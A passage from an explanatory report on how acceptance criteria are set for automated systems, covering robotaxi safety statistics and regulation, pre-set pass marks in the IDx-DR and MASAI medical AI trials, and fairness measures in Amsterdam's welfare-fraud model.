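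The baseline for the average driver also depends on which roads and years it covers. The figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers every American road, including fast rural ones. If people driving in the robotaxi's own city have a rate of only 0.7, the robotaxi is more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) identifies a similar gap in UN Regulation 157, the older rule on automated lane keeping. Unlike the EU rules, it doesn't tie acceptance criteria to the conditions a system was designed for. While the EU rules were in draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, warned that developers might set criteria for automated parking from decades-old national data. Roads have become safer since then, so old data sets a lenient baseline. ETSC wanted criteria stricter than the current accident record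 for the same service or area.

### From a criterion to a test plan

ISO 21448 (2022) is the international standard for harm caused by cars in which nothing has broken, for example when a working camera mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. It requires developers to set acceptance criteria before validation, when they gather evidence that the finished system is safe enough to release. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper that builds a formal vocabulary of risk partly from this standard, treats these criteria as defining the absence of unreasonable risk. Developers can choose a positive risk balance (less overall risk than human driving), ALARP (risk as low as reasonably practicable) or another criterion.

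The developer derives a validation target from each criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed to show that the system meets that criterion. For instance, a developer might accept one injury crash per million miles and allot a tenth of that, or one crash per ten million miles, to cases where the car fails to see a pedestrian in the dark. If the car meets a pedestrian crossing in the dark once every 1,000 miles, it will have 10,000 such encounters in ten million miles and may fail in only one of them. To show this with 95% confidence, the car has to get through about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

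Observing 30,000 encounters with pedestrians on public roads would take 30 million miles of driving. Engineers can stage the encounters one after another on a test track or in a simulator, but the safety argument then depends on how closely the staged pedestrians resemble real ones. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets out a procedure for such tests. Testers sample scenarios and score the outcomes by rule. Where safety has to be balanced against cost or performance, they also compare the likelihood and severity of failures with criteria for tolerable risk.

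Staged tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. Under ISO 21448, developers therefore also look for unknown hazardous scenarios, largely by driving on real roads, and judge the residual risk before release. Working out how much driving would be enough requires statistics.

### How many miles would prove it

Suppose deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). A developer that wants to be confident to a level C that its car is no deadlier than r has to drive far enough that this chance falls to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

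n = −ln(1 − C) / r.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is about 275 million miles (−ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the death rate). A car exactly as deadly as the average American driver would have only a one-in-20 chance of getting that far without a death. If 100 cars drove day and night at 25 miles per hour, they would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

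A stricter limit requires more miles. With no deaths, a car needs about 600 million miles to show that it meets the assumed limit for careful and competent drivers, 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and about 750 million to show that it meets the EU's hourly figure at 25 miles per hour. Each death increases the distance required. To meet the average-driver limit at the same confidence, a car needs about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

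All these distances are what it takes to show that a car is no worse than a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that showing a car is 20% safer than the average driver, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same 100 cars. They concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving alone before selling the product. Injuries are easier to study because they are much more common. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the required distance is 3.9 million miles, compared with 275 million for deaths.

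### What the driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, 275 million driverless miles seemed an unrealistic amount of testing. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had passed 270 million. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with estimates for human drivers covering the same distance in the same five metropolitan areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, a difference of 841, which means roughly 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

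The difference is larger for crashes that cause serious injury or death, which Waymo counts together. Its safety data to March 2026 show about three such crashes instead of 50, a reduction of 94%. A gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. By June the reduction was 95%. The comparison is Waymo's own, but researchers have published peer-reviewed work on the method, and insurance claims also show a reduction. A study cited by the UK government covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

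In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (January 2026) argued that robotaxis had not been proven safer. That position is now hard to defend for injuries in Waymo's five areas, but it is still defensible for deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles the formula requires. Waymo's record is also not free of deaths if they count regardless of blame. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others.

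These results can be generalized only so far. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). The formula also assumes one unchanging driver, but Waymo keeps updating its software, so some of the 270 million miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. A competitor with different sensors and software would need evidence from its own miles.

Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver, so its figures are most relevant to the positive risk balance. They also suggest that its cars would meet the stricter British standard on injuries. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average, so they would fall short only if careful and competent drivers had less than 18% of the average rate. In 2022 the company made a more direct comparison by simulating real fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona. It replaced one of the drivers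 first with a model of a human who is never impaired and always watches the road, and then with its own software. The model human avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software avoided 75%. The set of crashes was small, and Waymo designed both the software and the model human, but the study shows that developers can turn "careful and competent" into a measurable benchmark.

### What the public wants, and the cost of waiting

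Surveys suggest that being slightly safer than average would not satisfy many people. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging human-driven vehicles and others self-driving ones. The researchers compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted, and estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the existing one. Waymo's reductions of more than fivefold in injury crashes and twentyfold in serious ones meet the tolerable level on those measures, but not the hundredfold one.

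*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants, on why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. One reason is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving. Another is a general distrust of algorithms. The researchers tried to correct these biases and found them hard to change.

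British respondents have been more moderate, although officials asked them a different question. When the previous British government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of those who answered its consultation supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. People who answer consultations are not a random sample. The transport department later commissioned six workshops in three places, where participants moderately supported the standard. They often found the phrase ambiguous, but liked the standard better once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard.

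Meeting the strictest public demands would take time, and human drivers would go on killing people in the meantime. In another RAND report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves estimated how many lives could be lost by waiting. They simulated 500 possible futures and compared allowing automated cars onto American roads when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over 30 years, earlier introduction saved more lives in every future they examined, and the difference was more than half a million lives in many of them. Automated cars immediately replace more dangerous human drivers, and developers can use the experience gained on the road to improve the cars.

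The argument is strong if the cars are 10% safer, but Kalra's earlier calculation shows that nobody could confirm such a small reduction in deaths before release. A government adopting the 10% rule would have to rely on simulations and records of less serious crashes, and would sometimes approve a car that is 10% more dangerous. The public would also have to accept many deaths caused by machines while the technology improves. If a few shocking crashes led voters to demand a ban, early introduction could delay the benefits. These risks are a reason to start with small fleets and expand them as evidence comes in, not to wait for near-perfect cars. Starting small limits the harm from a mistaken approval.

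### Who is behind the average

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that automated cars should be safer than human drivers on average but does not think this is enough. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that total deaths can fall while particular groups suffer new harm. In a hypothetical city, 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die each year. Automated cars cut deaths in cars to 30 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. The cars have a positive risk balance because total deaths fall from 100 to 70, but twice as many pedestrians die, and those pedestrians may never have ridden in an automated car.

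One serious reply is that refusing these cars would mean 30 more deaths a year, and that there is no special reason to think the existing distribution of deaths is fair. But few people would find this sufficient if engineers could have protected the pedestrians at moderate cost, and a criterion that counts only total deaths gives a developer no reason to try to protect them.

Waymo reports large reductions in injury crashes, compared with human drivers, for the groups it counts outside the car: 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The overall improvement therefore does not appear to hide a higher risk to any of these groups, though the pedestrian figure is itself an average that includes children, wheelchair users and road workers. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Such a fault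 would barely change the overall injury rate unless a child were hit, but the company had to correct it whatever its average was. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have similarly argued that a machine should owe the same duty of care as a human driver, who cannot excuse running a red light by pointing to years without an accident.

Regulators can also set separate limits for particular groups. The draft British principles require self-driving vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, had warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers could mask important differences. The European Commission has drawn red lines for situations in which a car cannot avoid endangering someone's life. The car's software must not weigh people by personal characteristics or put the lives of people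 inside the car above those of people outside it.

Separate limits are harder to verify. If pedestrians account for a fifth of road deaths, showing that a car is no deadlier to them takes five times the mileage needed for road deaths overall, or almost 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death. For smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, no fleet is likely to drive enough miles, so regulators will have to rely on staged tests and investigations of individual incidents.

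### Who decided, and where the rules stand

In Britain, the two law reform bodies left the choice of safety standard to politicians. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission first consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the standard, and some thought all three options were too low. In 2022 the commissions recommended that the transport secretary choose and publish a standard. Parliament wrote the competent and careful driver standard into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a minimum and left ministers free to set a higher one.

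The UK government has proposed not to set a higher safety standard for self-driving cars. It argues that nobody has defined one in measurable terms, and that a stricter British rule would delay vehicles that could save lives. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials are too small to produce significant results, police records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures arrive after the minister has had to decide. These are good reasons not to rely on such a target for the first approvals, but weaker reasons not to set one for the annual review of the whole fleet, since the data for that will eventually exist.

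The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government plans to lay the final statement before Parliament for approval in 2027 (British Insurance Brokers' Association, 2026), so the principles are still a draft as of December 2026. Even after that, an approved car will not automatically be allowed to carry passengers everywhere. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in the capital, including congestion, accessibility and dealings with the emergency services as well as road danger.

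The European Commission wrote the EU's approval rules with the backing of a committee of member states' representatives, but the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and a national authority assesses the manufacturer's case. The Commission amended the rules in March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains that the amendment lifted the cap on the number of vehicles with automated valet parking that could be approved.

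American manufacturers need no federal safety approval before they sell a car. The federal road-safety agency can make them recall one whose defects pose an unreasonable risk, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. Waymo conducts its own safety review before deployment and has published the acceptance criteria it uses. In California in 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise had publicly claimed that its cars crashed less often than human drivers, but the state suspended its driverless permits, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

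A UN vehicle-standards forum adopted international rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, with support from the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Britain. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected them to take effect in about a month. The draft UN Regulation 185, which sets conditions for approving vehicles that other participating countries will recognise, is taking longer. A treaty notice issued on 30 July gives member countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so the regulation cannot come into force before the end of January 2027. It fails only if more than a fifth of them object. A parallel technical regulation exists for countries outside that system of mutual recognition, including the United States and China.

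Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both texts call for a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither text sets a single numerical threshold. A proposed official guide, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls that driver a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the concept, taking account of national differences, and no method would have priority over the others. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard using different definitions of that driver, unless the approval authorities insist on a common one.

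Under Britain's draft, a company that compares its car with human drivers would have to use data from comparable places and from people who represent sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers. Waymo, which plans to operate in London, has so far published comparisons with average drivers in five American metropolitan areas.

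## An AI test for diabetic eye disease: pass marks fixed before the trial

Medical tests give wrong results far more often than cars kill people, so researchers can measure a test's error rates on hundreds of patients, rather than the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure a car's death rate. In 2017 the American company IDx did this for IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose some or all of their vision each year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images.

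The company and the FDA had discussed beforehand how accurate the software should be. The targets were 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

### The trial

IDx designed the software for primary care clinics, which have no eye specialist. A staff member photographs both of the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy and should see a specialist. It can also reject the photographs as too poor to judge.

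In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the AI system on 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten American practices. The camera operators were existing staff who had never photographed a retina, and they received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote. The researchers treated the experts' grades as the truth.

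IDx paid for the trial and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, helped run it, so safeguards against bias mattered. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept the results from the company until the data were final. The expert readers, clinic staff and statisticians did not see the software's outputs during the study, and nobody analysed the results midway.

819 patients received a result from both the software and the experts. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who were ill and cleared 556 of the other 621. The results below include small statistical adjustments that the researchers had planned in advance.

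| | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software exceeded both targets. Specificity did so even at the low end of its confidence interval, which was above the 82.5% target. Measured sensitivity was 87.2%, above the 85% target, but its interval extends down to 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity under 75%. By the usual approximation, a trial would need nearly 900 patients with the disease for a measured sensitivity of 87.2% to rule out a true figure below 85%.

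Missing data add some doubt, because 40 patients had no complete expert grading. If every one of those grades had contradicted the software, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is still enough to rule out 75%. But the software rarely missed severe disease, flagging 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Part of the ten-point drop probably came from using novice photographers and a more demanding reference standard. This is a good reason to set pass marks for a trial in real clinics rather than for a laboratory test.

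### How the company and the regulator chose the marks

The pass marks came out of "years of discussions between IDx and the FDA", according to Medicine Iowa, a University of Iowa publication. Those discussions also produced a third measure, the share of patients for whom the software can give a result. This measure matters more when no doctor is present to examine the remaining patients. The software gave a result for 96.1% of patients.

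Neither the researchers nor the FDA published a calculation that derives 85% or 82.5% from the harm that errors do. Both said the figures reflected regulatory requirements and "anticipated enrollment numbers", so the marks depended partly on how many patients the company could recruit. The researchers needed 149 ill patients to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 75%. By the same kind of calculation, they would have needed about 530 to distinguish 85% from 80%.

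In a decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA explained why it found the remaining errors acceptable. It reasoned that a missed case may delay treatment, but retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test could catch it, and patients should see an eye specialist every year anyway. A wrong referral sends someone to an examination they were already supposed to have. But fewer than half of American patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, which is why IDx wanted to put the test in primary care. A specialist is unlikely to correct the software's mistake for someone who skips examinations, and an all-clear may give that person another reason to skip the next one. The company's submission contained no specific information on patients' perspectives.

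The FDA's authorisation also created rules for later devices of the same type. Makers must measure sensitivity and specificity and report confidence intervals, but the rules set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. A rival test, which the FDA cleared in 2022, had pass marks of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*.

### What the marks mean for 1,000 patients

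Suppose clinics screen 1,000 people with diabetes and 200 of them have more than mild retinopathy. That is close to the 19% rate among trial participants who were not recruited for their high blood sugar. A system that exactly met IDx-DR's targets would miss 30 of the 200 (15%) and wrongly refer 140 of the other 800 (17.5%).

| Performance | Ill people missed | People wrongly referred |
|---|---|---|
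| Rates the IDx-DR trial had to rule out | 50 | 180 |
| IDx-DR's targets | 30 | 140 |
| AEYE-DS's marks | 36 | 104 |
| IDx-DR's trial results | 26 | 74 |

AEYE-DS's pass marks allow six more missed cases than IDx-DR's targets but 36 fewer wrong referrals. The two are equally strict only if missing one ill person is as bad as wrongly referring six others. The same kind of ratio sets a classifier's decision threshold. IDx-DR's targets are preferable for anyone who thinks a missed case is worse than six wrong referrals.

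The number of errors also depends on how many of the patients are ill. If only 50 of the 1,000 were ill, a system at IDx-DR's targets would miss seven or eight of them and wrongly refer 166 people, about four for every correct referral. A specialist clinic with long waiting lists might find that intolerable, even though the software was as accurate as before.

### A specialist, current practice or no screening

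IDx-DR's targets are based on comparison with expert readers using excellent photographs, which few patients get. Ophthalmologists who examine the eye directly do worse by the same standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. These studies involved other patients and their results vary widely, but they suggest that requiring the system only to match a specialist would have meant a target below 85%.

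Current practice finds even fewer cases, because many patients never see the specialist. If half of the 200 ill people attend their examination and the specialist recognises 73% of cases, 73 people learn that they are ill. Software at the 85% mark would flag 170 if the clinic tested everyone during ordinary visits. But if only half of those 170 then saw the specialist, that would be 85 people, barely more than the 73. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether patients follow up, which the pass marks do not cover.

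Compared with no screening at all, even a sensitivity of 75% looks excellent, since the software would find 150 people whom nobody else was screening. Almost any test would pass on that basis. Current practice seems the fairest comparison for a clinic deciding whether to buy the software, because it is what the patients would otherwise get. But this comparison has the uncomfortable effect of setting a lower standard for software used on groups whose existing care is worse.

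Experts disagree about whether to accept this. Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, put the question to a panel of 14, including two patient advocates, using a trial of autonomous eye screening in young people as the example. Several panellists wanted to compare the software with an ophthalmologist, to judge whether wider access made up for any loss of accuracy. A few thought the software could be valuable even if it didn't perform as well as an ophthalmologist. Some feared "tiers of care", in which richer patients see a doctor and poorer ones get only the software. Panellists thought it important to tell doctors and patients when an organisation accepts a lower sensitivity because of cost. The study sets out the arguments, but a panel this small, made up mostly of professionals, can't show how many missed cases patients would tolerate.

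A commentary on the study, *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues that an accurate model has little value unless it improves what the health system achieves. It adds that a positive result can burden patients or services that lack the capacity to treat them.

### Non-inferiority: agreeing how much worse is acceptable

Researchers often use a non-inferiority trial to compare a new method with an established one. They have to show that the new method is not worse by more than an amount chosen beforehand, called the non-inferiority margin. This is a looser version of GAMAB, the transport rule that a new system must be at least as good as the old one. To pass, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to stay within the margin.

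The MASAI trial applied this method to breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the radiologists could see the scores. Two radiologists still read the mammograms with the highest score, but only one read the remaining nine in ten or so. The main danger was that radiologists would miss more tumours, which doctors would later diagnose as interval cancers, meaning cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one.

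Lång, Josefsson and colleagues decided to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers than under standard reading. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, they explain that they set the margin by considering "the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". In other words, they were willing to risk some missed cancers to save radiologists' time, which is scarce in many countries. They don't show how they arrived at 20%. A Swedish ethics authority approved the study and waived written consent. Women received information with their invitation and could opt out, which 127 of the first 80,160 did.

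*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20, so the software passed. The best estimate is that the software group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the data are also compatible with up to 18% more. The same results would have failed if the margin had been 15% instead of 20%.

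At the standard group's rate, a 20% increase would have meant about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The other results make an increase of that size look unlikely. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and an earlier analysis found that radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

The researchers had also set a limit at which they could halt the trial. After 80,000 women had enrolled, they would check whether screening with the software found more than three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about five in the existing programme. It found 6.1, and the trial continued. The limit was lenient, because if the software group had only just reached it, screening would have missed about 80 cancers among 40,000 women before the check. But the clinic did monitor how often radiologists called women back for more tests throughout the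 trial, since a fall could have been an early sign of missed cancers.

### What fixing the marks in advance prevents

If IDx had chosen its sensitivity target after seeing the data, it could have picked any figure up to 87% and announced a success. MASAI is an even better example, because its result came so close to the margin. The researchers published the 20% margin in 2023, while they were still waiting for the interval cancers to appear, which leaves little reason to suspect that they chose it to fit an upper limit of 18%. Writing the analysis down first also makes it harder to leave out patients with unfavourable results or stop the trial when the results happen to look good.

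Public registration lets outsiders check a trial's dates. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, tested a successor system with a handheld camera in 2023. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, enrolment began on 3 March and registration followed on 29 March. The protocol may well be older than the registration, but the public record alone can't establish that the endpoints were set before the first patient enrolled.

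A pass mark fixed in advance also has to be binding. For AEYE-DS, one Innolitics summary of the FDA file reports that specificity fell slightly below the goal when operators took two photographs of each eye. The reported justification was that this "does not involve any risks", because sensitivity was high and the software would not miss ill patients. Another summary on the same site lists only passing figures. If the first summary is right, the FDA cleared a device that had missed one of its marks, based on an argument that would have justified a lower mark from the start.

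Setting a pass mark before a trial does not ensure that it is a good one. MASAI's margin limits missed cancers but not overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm. At the 2023 analysis, screening with the software had found 60 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 under standard reading, and some of the women with these cancers may have had unnecessary treatment.

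A pass in one population also doesn't guarantee a pass in another. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast-imaging specialist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that the MASAI trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so they can't say whether the software works equally well for every group.

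Software also changes after the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers, the outcome that MASAI's margin concerns. IDx-DR's makers tested their update on data from the original trial and found a sensitivity of 87.7%, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Reusing the data makes the two versions easy to compare, but it is a weaker test than using new patients because the first trial's results had been public for years.

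### What the FDA asks for now

The FDA handles changes to software mainly through the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make, how it will test them and what acceptance criteria they must meet. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that satisfy it without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), in its account of the final guidance of August 2025, explains that an update outside the plan, or one that fails its criteria, needs a new submission. IDx-DR had an early version in 2018, a protocol specifying how large a change would require the company to return to the FDA.

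The plans have a basis in law, but the guidance on them is not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that a plan must include performance requirements for the changes made under it. Changes after the first release therefore also have a pass mark fixed in advance, though the manufacturer still proposes it.

FDA's broader advice on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. In it, the agency recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits people of different races, sexes and ages similarly. It also encourages companies to discuss new validation methods with its staff early, as IDx did. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

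Generative AI will need different criteria because a device that answers in free text has no single sensitivity to measure. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices. The agency proposes to judge their risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the approach. The FDA received more than 500 comments containing conflicting advice and plans to draft guidance in the current fiscal year.

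## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: fairness limits set before the pilot

IDx-DR's targets limited errors across all patients. Amsterdam's city government also wanted to control how a model's errors fell on different groups of people. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. Officials began designing it in 2019, chose a measure of fairness, corrected the model when it did badly on that measure, and piloted it on real applicants in 2023. Bias appeared again in the pilot, this time against the opposite groups, and the city abandoned the project.

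The fullest account comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city gave the reporters its code and documents but could not legally share applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and returned the totals.

### What the city wanted to prevent

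Dutch authorities had a bad record with such systems. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the whole government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam also used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and later admitted it had never tested whether the model singled out vulnerable groups.

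In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. This may delay the money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review article. A false positive puts an innocent person through an intrusive inquiry, often while they are short of money. A false negative also does harm, because someone who receives too much has to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose of the project was to prevent such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

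The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to end in a rejected application. It projected that the model, Smart Check, would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It also wanted the model to outperform caseworkers without being biased against vulnerable groups.

Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to the score. Applications that scored above the 0.56 threshold went forward for investigation.

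### Choosing a measure of fairness

A city that promises to treat groups equally has to decide what should be equal. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* applies four measures of fairness to the first version of Smart Check.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
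| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but its false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

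The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, because officials wanted each group to bear the same amount of harm from groundless investigations. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured the efficiency of the predictions. Their choice is defensible, but it makes the first model look better than the false positive rate does. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure, and 1.7 times as likely by the false positive rate, which counts only people who had done nothing wrong. An honest applicant would probably care more about the second figure.

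Every measure except statistical parity also depends on someone correctly deciding which flags were wrong. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators found fault more readily with foreign applicants, some wrong flags would be counted as correct, and those three measures would not reveal the error. Statistical parity would show that the model flagged foreign applicants more often, but not whether the difference was justified.

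Choosing a measure doesn't settle how large a gap is tolerable. Neither the city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam nor *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms, gives a maximum. The summary mentions only a condition that the city prevent unintended discrimination "with certainty".

### Why one fairness limit excludes another

The city could not have avoided the choice by requiring equality on every measure. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for benefits. In group A, 20% of applications contain serious errors, and in group B 10% do. In each group, a model finds 60% of the faulty applications, and 60% of its flags are correct.

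| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 200 | 100 |
| Faulty applications found | 120 | 60 |
| People flagged | 200 | 100 |
| People wrongly flagged | 80 | 40 |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive share | 8% | 4% |
| False-positive rate | 10% (80 of 800) | 4.4% (40 of 900) |

This model is equally good at finding cases in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

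To meet Amsterdam's measure, the model would have to wrongly flag the same number of people in each group. It could cut the wrong flags in group A from 80 to 40. If 60% of its flags there still had to be right, it could flag only 100 people in group A and would find 60 of the 200 faulty applications, or 30%, compared with 60% in group B. If it still had to find 120 of them, then 75% of its flags in group A would be right, compared with 60% in group B, and the developers would need a more accurate model for group A. They could also equalise the groups by wrongly flagging 40 more people in group B, but that would help nobody.

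The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let b be the share of a group's applications that are faulty, s the share of those that the model finds, and c the share of its flags that are correct. In a group of N people, the model makes b × s × N correct flags, and for every correct flag it makes (1 − c) / c wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − b) × N people with nothing wrong gives

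false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × s × (1 − c) / c.

Suppose a model finds the same share of actual cases in two groups, and the same share of its flags is correct in each. If the groups have different rates of actual cases, their false-positive rates must also differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags or finds no cases. Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about scores that predict reoffending. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves a related result. A risk score calibrated within each group cannot also give the same average score to both groups' actual cases and the same average to both groups' non-cases, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rate of actual cases.

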